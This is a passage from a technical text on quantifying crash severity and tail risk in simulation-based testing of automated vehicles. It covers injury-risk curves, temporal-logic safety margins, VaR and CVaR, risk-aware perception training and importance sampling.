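An injury-risk curve converts impact speed into a probability of injury. In *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, Monfort and Mueller (2024) fitted such curves to 202 crashes in which the front of a car, SUV or pickup truck struck a pedestrian aged 16 or over. They defined a serious injury as a death or an injury of level 3 or higher on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, a standard medical grading.

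For a vehicle of average bonnet height and a pedestrian of average age, with the small effect of sex also averaged out, their formula reduces to

P(serious injury) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), with u = −0.460 + 0.091 × (v − 42.79),

where v is the impact speed in km/h and 42.79 km/h is the average in their sample. Take an impact at 10 m/s, or 36 km/h:

1. The speed is 36 − 42.79 = −6.79 km/h relative to the average.
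2. This gives u = −0.460 + 0.091 × (−6.79) = −1.078.
3. The chance of serious injury is 1/(1 + e^1.078) = 0.25.

The table repeats the calculation at other speeds and adds the chance of death from the corresponding formula for fatal crashes.

| Impact speed | Squared speed (m²/s²) | Serious injury or death | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s (18 km/h) | 25 | 6% | 0.2% |
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 100 | 25% | 1.6% |
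| 15 m/s (54 km/h) | 225 | 64% | 13% |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 400 | 90% | 58% |

Squared speed is a fair substitute for the chance of serious injury to a pedestrian between 5 and 20 m/s. Both roughly quadruple from 5 to 10 m/s, and again from 10 to 20 m/s. At higher speeds the injury risk levels off near 100 per cent while the square keeps growing. Squared speed is a poor substitute for the chance of death because that chance rises much faster, by a factor of 36 from 10 to 20 m/s.

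If the cost of a run is the chance of serious injury and each run involves one pedestrian, the average cost is the expected number of serious injuries per run. The formula must apply only to runs with a collision, because it gives a risk of 1.3 per cent even at a speed of zero. A tester who entered a speed of zero for every safe run would record injuries in runs where nobody was hit. The data exclude impacts below 5 km/h, so the curve is an extrapolation below that speed.

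The choice of curve also matters. Monfort and Mueller found that a pedestrian's risk of serious injury at 56 km/h was 52 per cent when the vehicle's bonnet was as high as a typical passenger car's and 90 per cent when it was as high as a typical pickup truck's. Across their whole sample, the risk reached 10 per cent at 24 km/h. In *TARGET setting for high severity collisions*, Campolettano, Scanlon and colleagues used German data to put the 10 per cent threshold for pedestrians at 34 km/h, a speed at which the American formula gives a risk of about 22 per cent. Monfort and Mueller attribute most of the difference between the two countries to taller American vehicles, since their curve for a car of typical height resembled a German one. Neither curve was made for heavy trucks.

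Injury risk also depends on who is hit. In *TARGET setting for high severity collisions*, the 10 per cent threshold is 49 km/h for cyclists and motorcyclists. For cars, the thresholds are closing speeds of 73 km/h when the car is struck on the occupant's side, 99 km/h in a frontal collision between cars and 126 km/h in a rear-end collision. A cost based on speed alone would rate a rear-end collision at 60 km/h as worse than hitting a pedestrian at 40 km/h, though the pedestrian is far more likely to be seriously injured.

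These curves depend on records of past crashes, in which severe crashes are over-represented because minor ones often go unreported. An uncorrected curve would therefore be too high. Monfort and Mueller corrected for this by weighting their crashes to match national injury statistics. Lubbe, Jeppsson and colleagues, in *Injury risk curves to guide safe speed limits on Swedish roads*, added estimated numbers of non-injury crashes to German data.

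The most detailed option on Moss's list is a cost model whose inputs include impact severity, the people or vehicles involved, and whether the road is urban or rural. Its output combines the likelihood of death, the expense of injuries and the damage to property. The earlier report by Moss and colleagues describes one such measure, expected compensation costs, which covers everyone injured and includes medical costs and lost earnings. A model like this requires injury curves for each type of victim, a price for each outcome, and a simulator that identifies what was hit.

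### Safety margins

A near miss and an uneventful drive both have a cost of zero. All 2,000 Monte Carlo runs of the truck planner had the same cost, so a sampling method could not use it to tell where to look for failures. It can use a safety margin instead, which is positive if a run meets a requirement and negative if the run violates it. The size of the margin shows how far the run was from the boundary. Sampling methods can use the margin to move from ordinary runs towards failures, then use the cost to score the failures they reach.

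Testers often write the requirement in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. Innes and Ramamoorthy use the formula

□[0,T] (‖p₁ − p₂‖ ≥ 2),

where p₁ and p₂ are the positions of the two cars in metres. The square means "always", and the subscript gives the period from the start of the run to its end at time T. Together they require the cars to stay at least 2 m apart throughout. The language also has operators for "eventually" and "until". With the latter, a tester can state that a car must not overtake until the oncoming lane is clear.

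The classical margin for an "always" formula is the smallest value over the run. If dₜ is the distance at time step t, then

r = minimum over t of (dₜ − 2).

A run has a margin of +0.3 m if the closest distance between the cars is 2.3 m, and −0.5 m if it is 1.5 m.

This margin depends on a single moment and ignores how long the danger lasted. Innes and Ramamoorthy test two alternatives. One of them, arithmetic-geometric mean robustness, replaces the minimum with an average. Suppose one run has margins of 8, 1 and 8 m at three time steps, and another stays at 2 m. The first run is more dangerous by the minimum (1 m against 2 m), but the second is more dangerous by the geometric mean (2 m against 4 m).

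The second alternative, smooth cumulative robustness, adds up smoothed versions of the minimum. A common smooth approximation to the minimum is

−(1/k) log Σₜ e^(−k rₜ),

where rₜ is the margin at step t and a larger k brings the result closer to the true minimum. Every time step now has some influence, which helps methods that improve a run by small adjustments. But smoothing can produce the wrong sign. A run that stays at a margin of 2 m for 100 steps gets a value of −2.6 with k = 1, as if it had violated the requirement, and +1.5 with k = 10.

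Innes and Ramamoorthy ranked the same 10,000 random simulations with all three margins. The top-ranked run under the classical margin was the one with the smallest single distance. Under the averaged margin, it was a run whose closest distance was slightly larger but which stayed close for longer, and under the smooth margin, it was a run in between. The choice of margin can therefore affect which runs an adaptive sampling method learns from.

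### Near misses

Distance is a crude measure of danger, because 10 m is ample in a queue and very little on a motorway. Time to collision divides the gap by the closing speed, which gives the time left before impact if neither vehicle changes speed. Required deceleration is the braking needed to avoid the impact. If the car ahead holds a constant speed, this equals the closing speed squared divided by twice the gap.

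Two situations can have the same time to collision but different required decelerations. A car that closes a 20 m gap at 10 m/s has a time to collision of 2 s and must brake at 2.5 m/s². A car that closes a 40 m gap at 20 m/s also has 2 s, but must brake at 5 m/s², much closer to the 7 m/s² that the truck planner's vehicle could achieve. Required deceleration shows how much braking capacity remains, but it assumes that the car reacts at once. *Criticality Metrics*, a catalogue that describes and assesses such measures for automated vehicles, warns that each practical use needs its own detailed analysis.

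O'Kelly and colleagues used the lowest time to collision in each run as their margin. They measured it from the centre of the car, and they point out that this made sideswipes score as more dangerous than front or rear collisions. The side of a car is closer to its centre than the bumper is. If the side is 1 m from the centre and the bumper is 2.5 m away, a closing speed of 10 m/s gives a time to collision at contact of 0.1 s for a side impact and 0.25 s for a frontal one. This difference reflects the shape of the car, not how badly anyone is hurt.

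Margins are unreliable guides to crash severity. The classical margin for the 2 m requirement is −2 m for every collision, whether at walking pace or at motorway speed, because the distance between two cars cannot fall below zero. A margin that takes duration into account can rank crashes in the wrong order. Suppose that a truck follows a car, a tester records the gap once per second, and the margin is minus the mean shortfall below 2 m, counting zero for every second in which the gap is at least 2 m. In one run, the truck follows 1 m behind and finally bumps the car at 1 m/s. In another, it approaches from far behind and hits the car at 10 m/s. The first run gets the worse margin because the gap is below 2 m for more of the run, even though the collision is milder.

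| Run | Gap each second (m) | Classical margin | Averaged margin | Cost (squared impact speed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailgating | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | −2 m | −1.2 m | 1 m²/s² |
| Fast approach | 40, 30, 20, 10, 0 | −2 m | −0.4 m | 100 m²/s² |

Tailgating is three times as bad as the fast approach when measured by the averaged margin, but the fast approach is a hundred times as bad when measured by cost. A sampling method guided by this margin would concentrate on long spells of tailgating and could miss the severe crashes that account for most of the expected cost. Time to collision would serve better, since it falls steadily from 4 s during the fast approach and gives no warning of the slow bump until the last second.

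### The dispute over a single scale

Putting every failure on one scale makes driving systems comparable. If a new version of a planner crashes less often but at higher speeds, separate figures for frequency and severity do not settle whether it is an improvement. Engineers can settle this by comparing the versions' expected cost, or their value at risk or conditional value at risk, which describe the worst runs. All three measures require one number per run.

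The main objection to a single scale is that it needs exchange rates between deaths, injuries and damage. Suppose that, in a billion runs, planner A causes 2 serious injuries and 100 cases of minor damage, while planner B causes 1 serious injury and 1,100 cases of minor damage. If a serious injury counts as much as 500 cases of minor damage, A has the lower total loss, 1,100 against 1,600. If it counts as much as 2,000 cases, B has the lower total, 3,100 against 4,100. The simulations cannot determine the rate. Pricing injuries by compensation does not avoid the problem, because a model that includes lost earnings can assign a lower cost to the same injury when the victim earns less.

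In the comparison by Moss and colleagues, which of two driving systems ranks as riskier depends on the weights in the risk score. Across six scenarios, a search for failures made the Intelligent Driver Model crash in 88 per cent of runs, with an average closing speed of 1.05. A planner that optimises its path a short time ahead crashed in 33 per cent, with an average closing speed of 2.46. These percentages are not failure probabilities, because the search provokes failures. The overall risk score combined seven figures and gave those describing how easily the system fails ten times the weight of those describing cost. On this score, the Intelligent Driver Model was nearly twice as risky, at 74 against 39. Applying equal weights to the published averages would reverse the order.

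Defenders of a single scale can answer that anyone who approves one planner over another applies some exchange rate, even an unwritten one, and that people can at least criticize a published rate. Testers can also store the impact speed and type of victim for every crash and recompute the cost under several rates without running new simulations. In the example above, planner B is better at any rate over 1,000 cases of damage per injury, and people who disagree about the exact rate may still agree that it is above 1,000.

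Another objection is that these costs ignore who caused the crash. If a car cuts in so sharply that no truck could stop in time, the truck's planner still receives the full cost. O'Kelly and colleagues defend leaving blame out, arguing that fault is partly subjective and that no set of rules can cover every case. Their example is a vehicle that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck behind it. They prefer a measure without blame, combined with an estimate of how likely each dangerous situation is. A simple check for sensor-noise tests is to run the scenario without noise. If the truck crashes even with perfect perception, sensor errors are not needed to explain the collision.

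Blame can also be kept separate from severity. In *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023), the driverless taxi operator Waymo treats the potential severity of a conflict and the vehicle's role in it as separate dimensions of its acceptance criteria. The role is whether the vehicle started the conflict or responded to it.

*The Quantitative Risk Norm* (Warg, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) proposes dividing severity in a similar way, into consequence classes that each have a maximum frequency. Its example has three classes for injuries and three for lesser consequences, such as damaging bodywork or forcing other drivers into emergency manoeuvres. Developers sort every conceivable incident into non-overlapping types, such as pedestrian collisions below and above a certain speed, and estimate how much each type contributes to each class. The total for each class must not exceed its limit.

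Injury curves can supply these contributions. Suppose a vehicle hits pedestrians at about 18 km/h three times per million hours and at about 54 km/h 0.2 times per million hours. With the risks in the table above, the frequency of serious or fatal injuries is

3 × 0.06 + 0.2 × 0.64 ≈ 0.31 per million hours.

If the limit is 0.25, the vehicle exceeds it and fails, however little property damage it causes.

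Separate classes still involve value judgements, because someone has to set the limits. Warg and colleagues leave these limits open and expect society and customers to decide how much risk is acceptable. Separate classes also don't rank two planners when one has fewer deaths and the other has fewer injuries.

Dividing failures into severity classes can require more simulation. If only one failure in a hundred belongs to the most severe class, plain Monte Carlo sampling needs a hundred times as many runs to estimate that class with the same relative error. For a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ and a relative error of 10 per cent, that means 10 billion runs instead of 100 million. Where the classes describe injuries, injury curves reduce the number of runs needed, because even a slow collision then contributes a small probability to the severe classes.

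## Expected cost and measures of the tail

To compare two planners, engineers have to condense the costs of thousands or millions of runs into a few numbers. These numbers all refer to runs drawn from the disturbance model, not to crashes that a failure search provoked.

### Five summary measures

- The expected cost, E[Z], is the average over all runs, including safe ones.
- The cost given failure, E[Z | Z > 0], is the average over failing runs only.
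- The value at risk, VaR(ε), is the smallest cost that at most a fraction ε of runs exceed. In symbols, VaR(ε) = min{z : P(Z > z) ≤ ε}.
- The conditional value at risk, CVaR(ε), is the average cost of the worst fraction ε of runs.
- The worst case is the highest cost that any possible run can have.

Safe runs add nothing to the average, so, as in the braking example, the first two measures differ only by the failure probability:

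E[Z] = P(Z > 0) × E[Z | Z > 0].

Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, define CVaR by averaging VaR over all tail fractions u up to ε:

CVaR(ε) = (1/ε) ∫ VaR(u) du, with u running from 0 to ε.

In the braking example, where a car crashes if it misjudges the distance by more than 5 m, the worst 10⁻⁸ of runs are those with an error above 5.61 m, or about one in 29 failures. VaR(10⁻⁸) is the cost at an error of 5.61 m, 14 × 0.61 ≈ 8.6 m²/s². The average error in these runs is 5.78 m, so CVaR(10⁻⁸) is 14 × 0.78 ≈ 10.9 m²/s².

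In the worst case in that example, the car perceives the obstacle as so far away that it never brakes. The cost is then the square of the car's initial speed, whether the standard deviation of the noise is 1 m or 1 cm. Kim notes that the worst case is less informative than VaR or CVaR when it is extremely unlikely.

Published CVaR figures don't all define α the same way, so anyone comparing them has to check the definition. Majumdar and Pavone use α for the tail fraction, so α = 0.01 refers to the worst 1 per cent of runs. Kim uses α for one minus the tail fraction, so the same measure is CVaR at α = 0.99. Under Majumdar and Pavone's convention, α = 0.99 would average over the worst 99 per cent of runs, which for rare failures is almost the same as the expected cost.

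### When failures are rarer than the tail fraction

CVaR adds nothing to the expected cost if the failure probability p is at or below ε. In that case, at most a fraction ε of runs cost more than zero, so VaR(ε) is zero. The worst fraction ε of runs then contains every failure, plus enough safe runs to make up the rest. Its average cost is

CVaR(ε) = [p × E[Z | Z > 0] + (ε − p) × 0] / ε = E[Z]/ε.

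With ε fixed, this is the expected cost multiplied by a constant, so it ranks any two planners in the same order as the expected cost does if both fail with probability at most ε.

Suppose that system A crashes in a run with probability 10⁻⁴ at a cost of 10, and system B with probability 10⁻⁵ at a cost of 100. Both have an expected cost of 0.001. In a million runs, A crashes 100 times on average and B 10 times, for a total cost of 1,000 either way. The worst 1 per cent, or 10,000 runs, include all the crashes of either system, so CVaR(0.01) is 1,000/10,000 = 0.1 for both. But the worst 10 runs are all crashes, with an average cost of 10 for A and 100 for B.

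| Tail fraction ε | VaR, system A | VaR, system B | CVaR, system A | CVaR, system B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10⁻³ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10 | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10 | 100 | 10 | 100 |

CVaR differs between the two systems only when ε is below 10⁻⁴, the failure probability of A. At ε = 10⁻⁵, VaR and CVaR rank the systems in opposite orders. A has a VaR of 10 and B has a VaR of zero, because B's crashes are just rare enough to fall outside the threshold, but B's CVaR is ten times A's.

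A tester therefore needs a rough estimate of the failure probability p before choosing ε. If ε equals p, CVaR is the expected cost given failure. If ε is smaller than p, CVaR is the average cost of the worst fraction ε/p of failures, which is useful when some crashes are much more severe than others, but estimating it needs a sample with many severe crashes. The failure probability and the expected cost given failure are enough to distinguish A from B when reported together.

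The usual values of ε, between 0.01 and 0.1, suit problems in which most outcomes have a positive cost. Kim tested a simulated agent on a 20-by-20 grid. At each step, the agent had a 10 per cent chance of perceiving itself three cells away from its true position. VaR was 12.0 at ε = 0.1 and 18.1 at ε = 0.01, and CVaR was 14.7 and 20.7 respectively. The four figures all differ because nearly every cell had some cost, so even ordinary runs had a positive cost.

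Rare failures also expose a problem with a common definition of CVaR as the average cost of all runs at or above VaR, E[Z | Z ≥ VaR(ε)]. If the cost has a continuous distribution, this agrees with the average over the worst fraction ε. If VaR is zero, however, every run is at or above it, and the formula gives the plain expected cost. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, work out this case for financial losses, using "expected shortfall" as another name for CVaR. Replacing "at or above" with "above" overshoots instead, because the formula then gives the cost given failure. For system A at ε = 0.01, the three versions are:

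- 0.001 for the average of runs at or above VaR
- 0.1 for the average of the worst 1 per cent of runs
- 10 for the average of runs above VaR.

The talk abstract *Risk management using conditional Value-at-Risk* describes the correct CVaR as a weighted average of VaR and the mean cost above VaR. For system A the weights are 0.99 and 0.01, so CVaR is 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. Kim defines CVaR as the mean cost "at or above" VaR, but the sample formula in the same thesis gives the correct value.

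### Axioms for a risk measure

Majumdar and Pavone approach the choice of measure by asking what properties any sensible one should have. They imagine a Robot Certification Agency that requires the owner of a robot to deposit an amount of money, ρ(Z), to cover the random cost Z of operating it. The deposit is the measure of risk. They assume that costs are in money, so testers would first have to convert a cost such as squared impact speed. They then propose six axioms:

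- Monotonicity: if Z is no higher than Z′ in every possible outcome, then ρ(Z) ≤ ρ(Z′).
- Translation invariance: adding a fixed charge c to every outcome adds c to the deposit.
- Positive homogeneity: multiplying all costs by the same factor multiplies the deposit by that factor, as in a change of currency.
- Subadditivity: ρ(Z + Z′) ≤ ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′), so combining two risks never requires more than the two separate deposits.
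- Comonotone additivity: if Z and Z′ always rise and fall together, ρ(Z + Z′) = ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′), because neither can offset the other.
- Law invariance: two costs with the same probability distribution require the same deposit.

CVaR satisfies all six properties. Subadditivity is the least obvious. It holds because CVaR(ε) is the highest average cost over any set of runs that makes up a fraction ε of the total. In the worst such set for the combined cost Z + Z′, the average of Z is at most the CVaR of Z, and the average of Z′ is at most the CVaR of Z′. These two averages add up to the CVaR of Z + Z′, which is therefore at most the sum of the separate CVaRs. The CVaR of the sum equals the sum of the CVaRs if Z and Z′ rise and fall together, because the same runs are then the worst for both.

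VaR satisfies every axiom except subadditivity. Acerbi and Tasche show this with two losses that never occur together, each with a probability below ε but with a total probability above it. In a truck test, these could be hitting the car that cuts in and being hit from behind. Each might happen in 0.6 per cent of runs at a cost of 100, with every run ending at the first collision. Each hazard then has a VaR(0.01) of zero, but together they occur in 1.2 per cent of runs and have a VaR of 100. A company that assigned the two hazards to separate teams could find no risk in either. The CVaR is 60 for each hazard and 100 for both together, which is less than the sum of 120.

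VaR also doesn't depend on how high the costs beyond its threshold are. Majumdar and Pavone compare two systems, each with three possible outcomes of probability 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The costs are 1, 2 and 3 for the first system, and 1, 1.99 and ten billion for the second. At ε = 0.3, VaR is 2 for the first system and 1.99 for the second, so a planner that minimises VaR would choose the second, even though it could be catastrophic. CVaR is about 2.7 for the first system and almost seven billion for the second. In 2014 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, replaced VaR with CVaR in its guidelines on market risk.

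Another popular measure in robotics, the mean plus a multiple of the variance, violates monotonicity. Majumdar and Pavone give the example of a controller with four equally likely costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Raising the lowest cost from 1 to 2 makes one outcome worse and none better. But it also reduces the variance, so the mean plus the variance falls from 3.75 to 3.44.

The expected cost and the worst case also satisfy the axioms, so the axioms alone do not determine whether to use CVaR. Majumdar and Pavone cite a theorem that every measure satisfying all six is a weighted average of CVaRs at different tail fractions. This extends the result about systems A and B to every such measure with all its weight on tail fractions of 10⁻⁴ or more. Each CVaR in the average then equals the expected cost divided by its tail fraction ε, so the two systems tie.

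Majumdar and Pavone themselves doubt whether subadditivity and comonotone additivity apply to low-level control, where a robot cannot perform the parts of a task separately. They also warn that assessments based on CVaR can be inconsistent over time. Suppose that half of all runs take place in fog, where every run costs 4, and half in clear air, where a quarter of the runs cost 8 and the rest cost nothing. With ε = 0.5, CVaR is 4 in both fog and clear air, so a system with a limit of 4 passes in either weather. Over all runs together, the worst half consists of all the runs that cost 8 and three quarters of the foggy ones. Their average cost is 5, so the same system fails when the weather is unknown. Applying a risk measure one time step at a time avoids this inconsistency, but Majumdar and Pavone concede that the resulting number is harder to interpret.

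### The case for plain expected cost

The expected total cost of several events is the sum of their expected costs, whether or not the failures are related. If a fleet meets a million cut-ins a year, its expected annual cost is a million times the expected cost of one cut-in, or 1,000 for both A and B. No such rule holds for VaR, and the sum of the individual CVaRs is only an upper bound on the CVaR of the total.

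When failures are independent, the actual annual cost of a large fleet is also close to the expected cost. With system A, the fleet has about 100 crashes a year, and the standard deviation of the total cost is 10 per cent of its mean. With system B, it has about 10 crashes a year, and the standard deviation is 32 per cent of the mean. For a fleet a hundred times as large, these percentages would fall to 1 and 3.2, and a deposit only slightly above the expected cost would cover the actual cost in almost every year.

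Majumdar and Pavone object to relying on averages in driving. They doubt that a passenger would be reassured to hear that the car does not crash on average, and they call adjusting the cost function to penalise severe outcomes "cost function hacking". Their objection is weaker when the cost is itself a meaningful quantity, such as the chance of serious injury. The average is then the expected number of injuries, which matters to the public however the crashes are distributed. If people consider one crash at a cost of 100 worse than ten crashes at a cost of 10, the scale understates the severe crash, and it is reasonable to correct the scale.

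The argument's weak point is its assumption that failures are independent, since all vehicles in a fleet may run the same software and drive through the same fog. Suppose that system B still fails in one cut-in per 100,000 on average, but that all the failures come in one year out of ten, when a faulty update causes 100 crashes. The expected annual cost is still 1,000, but the CVaR of the annual total at ε = 0.1 is 10,000, the cost of the bad year, compared with about 1,600 if the failures were independent. Costs are rare in single runs but common over whole years, so CVaR is informative here because the company applies it to annual totals.

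### Training a detector to avoid dangerous errors

CVaR can also measure how dangerous a particular perception error is. Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, use it to train detectors so that their remaining errors do less harm. The method requires the controller and a rough model π(x | s) of how likely each perception error x is in each true state s. For every combination of state and error, it computes the distribution of the eventual cost, assuming that later errors follow π. It does this backwards through time:

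1. At the last time step, the state determines the cost.
2. One step earlier, the controller reacts to the perceived state s + x, which gives a probability for each possible next state.
3. The cost distribution for the pair (s, x) is a mixture of the distributions for the next states and errors, weighted by how likely they are.
4. The calculation repeats step 3 until it reaches the start.

The risk of an error, ρ(s, x), is the CVaR of the resulting distribution. Corso and colleagues define α as one minus the tail fraction. They use CVaR instead of the expected cost because the detector does not exist yet and π may be wrong. Rare failures cause less difficulty here than in a test of whole runs because the cost is often positive. The calculation starts from states in which a failure may already be close, and the cost in both of their tests depends on how near the system came to failing.

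Training normally minimises a loss L that measures the size of the perception errors. Corso and colleagues add the risk of each error to it:

L(s, ŝ) + λρ(s, ŝ − s),

where ŝ is the perceived state and λ sets the weight of the risk. The added term can distinguish between errors of equal size. In their test with a pendulum that a controller has to keep upright, the pendulum leans 0.2 radians to one side. If the perception system puts it at 0.4 radians, the controller still pushes it back towards the vertical. If the system perceives it as upright, the controller does nothing and the pendulum continues to fall.

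They also use ρ to decide where to collect training data, sampling each state in proportion to

w(s) = maximum over x of ρ(s, x) − ρ(s, 0).

A state's weight is the difference in risk between the worst perception error and no error. A state in which a crash is already unavoidable has a high risk but a weight of zero, because perfect perception would not help.

The pendulum stayed up for an average of 234 out of 500 time steps with ordinary training and 492 with the added risk term. In a separate test with only 50 training examples, choosing them by weight raised the average from 152 to 500. The gains were smaller at the smallest tail fraction, where the averages were 391 steps with the risk term and 273 with the weighted examples. Corso and colleagues suggest that extreme pessimism makes failure look unavoidable in every state, so training no longer favours accurate perception.

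Their main test case was an aircraft that uses a camera to detect and avoid other aircraft. A detector either reports an aircraft or misses it, so the risk term interpolates between the risks of these two outcomes according to the detector's confidence. They simulated 1,000 encounters that would all lead to a near mid-air collision if neither aircraft took action. A near mid-air collision was defined as coming within 100 m horizontally and 50 m vertically. Compared with ordinary training, the risk term alone reduced near mid-air collisions slightly, the weighted training data reduced them by 33 per cent, and both together reduced them by 37 per cent.

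The retrained detector found only slightly more aircraft overall, detecting 39 per cent of those in a separate set of images compared with 38 per cent before, and false alarms did not become more common. The improvement came from detecting aircraft when there was just enough time to avoid them. This supports the earlier finding on road vehicles that an overall miss rate is a poor guide to safety.

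The evidence for CVaR itself is weaker, because the aircraft results do not compare different tail fractions and the expected cost might have worked just as well. The encounters were also simple, with both aircraft flying straight apart from avoidance manoeuvres. Corso and colleagues also note that their method assumes each perception error depends only on the current state. This matters for cars because it excludes trackers that combine several images. The tables of states and errors would also become very large in traffic with many vehicles.

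### When the noise distribution is uncertain

CVaR offers some protection against errors in the disturbance model p. Majumdar and Pavone explain that any measure satisfying the first four axioms equals the highest expected cost over some set of probability distributions. For CVaR(ε), the set contains every distribution under which no outcome is more than 1/ε times as likely as under p. At ε = 0.01, CVaR is therefore the expected cost if the worst outcomes are 100 times as likely as under p.

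That factor is too small to cover some plausible errors in p. In the braking example, replacing one reading in a thousand with a noisier one multiplied the failure probability by about 170, and replacing the normal noise with Laplace noise of the same standard deviation multiplied it by nearly 1,500.

Worst-case CVaR accounts for uncertainty about p by taking the highest CVaR over a set of noise distributions. *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR* (Kishida, 2025) uses the set of all distributions with a given mean and covariance, which testers can often estimate from data. This set includes normal noise and noise with much heavier tails.

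Kishida shows how much such distributions can differ by testing a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. The test images came from six types of distribution with the same mean and covariance as real images of the digit 6. The network recognised every image as a 6 when the distribution was uniform or normal, but only 94.3 per cent when it was Student's t, which has heavy tails. The network's average margin in favour of 6 over the worst fifth of images was 4.28 for the normal distribution and −0.09 for Student's t.

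The worst-case CVaR is very conservative because it covers all these distributions. Kishida shows that, for n random values with mean zero, the worst-case CVaR of their combined squared size, measured relative to their covariance, is n/ε. For a single sensor error with a standard deviation of 1 m and ε = 0.01, this gives 100 m², equivalent to an error of 10 m. With normal noise, the CVaR is only 8.4 m², equivalent to an error of 2.9 m. The gap widens for rarer events. At ε = 10⁻⁶, the equivalent error is 1,000 m in the worst case and 5.1 m with normal noise.

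For the braking example, the table shows the highest value each measure can take under any noise with the same mean and standard deviation.

| Measure | Normal noise | Worst distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.038 |
| Expected cost (m²/s²) | 7.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.69 |
| CVaR at ε = 0.01 (m²/s²) | 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 69 |

Under the worst error distribution for the expected cost and CVaR, the sensor places the obstacle 10.1 m too far away in about one approach in 103 and is accurate to within 10 cm in all others. An occasional false reflection could have this effect, but a bound that allows for it is nearly a million times the estimate for normal noise. Proving a failure probability below one in a million from the mean and standard deviation alone would require a sensor with a standard deviation of 5 mm for the car's 5 m margin.

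The bound still relies on a correct mean and covariance, so an unnoticed bias can invalidate it. Kishida advises choosing ε based on the amount of data and checking the result against held-out data. The method also requires the weights of the neural network, which a tester of black-box driving software does not have. Such a tester could instead fit several plausible noise models to the recorded errors, estimate the CVaR under each and report the highest. This is far less conservative than allowing every distribution with the same mean and covariance, but it protects only against the noise models the tester included.

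## Sampling failures more often and correcting for it

Importance sampling draws noise trajectories from a distribution under which failures are common, so a few hundred runs can give as accurate an estimate as millions of ordinary ones. The tester replaces the disturbance model p(X) with a proposal distribution q(X) during simulation, then multiplies the cost of each run by an importance weight, p(X)/q(X). A run whose noise trajectory is a thousand times as likely under q as under p gets a weight of 1/1000.

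With N runs drawn from q, the estimate of the expected cost is

(1/N) × Σ c(Xᵢ) × p(Xᵢ)/q(Xᵢ), with i running from 1 to N.

To estimate the failure probability instead, the tester replaces the cost with 1 for every failing run and 0 for every safe one.

The weights make the estimate unbiased, which means that its average over many repetitions of the whole test equals the true value. Averaging one weighted cost over q shows why:

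∫ c(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × q(x) dx = ∫ c(x)p(x) dx = E[Z].

Any proposal q cancels out as long as it meets Kim's one condition, that q(x) is positive wherever c(x)p(x) is not zero. So q must be able to produce every noise trajectory that causes a failure, but it may leave out safe ones.

The choice of q does affect the variance. If μ is the true value of the quantity, the variance of the estimate is σ²/N, with

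σ² = ∫ [c(x)p(x) − μq(x)]² / q(x) dx.

The variance is zero if q(x) = c(x)p(x)/μ. Every weighted cost then equals μ, so a single run would give the right answer. Nobody can use this proposal because it depends on the unknown μ, but practical methods try to approximate it. For estimating the failure probability, the ideal proposal samples only failures, in the proportions in which they occur under p. For estimating the expected cost, it also favours severe failures in proportion to their cost. Because q(x) is in the denominator of the variance formula, a proposal that almost never produces some important failures can have a very large or even infinite variance.

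### Choosing a proposal for the braking example

In the braking example, the car crashes if it overestimates the distance by more than 5 m, and the error X is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 m. A natural proposal is a normal distribution centred on 5 with the same standard deviation, so that half of all runs fail. The importance weight is

w(x) = φ(x)/φ(x − 5) = e^(12.5 − 5x).

A run exactly at the threshold has a weight of about 3.7 × 10⁻⁶, and each further metre of error divides the weight by about 150.

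The number of runs depends on the average squared weight of failing runs. Let Q(a) be the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds a. Then

∫ w(x)² φ(x − 5) dx = e²⁵ × Q(10), with x running from 5 to infinity.

The rest is arithmetic:

1. e²⁵ × Q(10) = 7.20 × 10¹⁰ × 7.62 × 10⁻²⁴ = 5.49 × 10⁻¹³.
2. The square of the true failure probability is (2.867 × 10⁻⁷)² = 8.22 × 10⁻¹⁴.
3. The ratio of the two is 6.68. Subtracting 1 gives 5.68, the variance of a single run divided by the squared true value.
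4. A relative error of 10 per cent requires 5.68/N = 0.01, so N is about 570.

For the expected cost, each squared weight is multiplied by (x − 5)², and the constant factor of 14 cancels. The calculation becomes

e²⁵ × [101 × Q(10) − 10 × φ(10)] / [φ(5) − 5 × Q(5)]² − 1 = 2.66,

which gives about 270 runs. The bracket in the numerator is another difference between nearly equal numbers, so it needs many digits.

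At the truck simulator's pace, 570 runs take seven and a half hours, compared with 520 years for Monte Carlo sampling.

Estimating the expected cost takes fewer runs than estimating the failure probability because this proposal suits it better. About 90 per cent of the failure probability comes from errors within 43 cm of the threshold, but only 17 per cent of the draws land there. The same share of the expected cost comes from errors within 69 cm of the threshold, where 25 per cent of the draws land.

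Making failures more frequent does not always help, as the table shows for other centres.

| Centre of proposal | Runs that fail | Runs needed for failure probability | Runs needed for expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m (Monte Carlo) | 1 in 3.5 million | 350 million | 680 million |
| 3 m | 2.3% | 6,000 | 5,000 |
| 5 m | 50% | 570 | 270 |
| 7 m | 97.7% | 4,000 | 1,500 |
| 10 m | over 99.9999% | 120 million | 30 million |

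When the proposal is centred on 10 m, almost every run ends in a crash. But most of the errors in those runs are far larger than the ones that cause nearly all real crashes, so their weights are tiny, and the estimate depends on the few draws just above 5 m.

### The cross-entropy method

For real software, nobody knows in advance where the failures lie, so testers have to learn the proposal from the runs themselves. The cross-entropy method does this in rounds:

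1. Choose a family of distributions with adjustable parameters, such as normal distributions with any mean, and start at or near p.
2. Draw a batch of noise trajectories from the current proposal, simulate them and rank the runs by safety margin.
3. Keep a fixed share of the worst runs, for example 10 per cent. If more than that share failed, keep all the failures.
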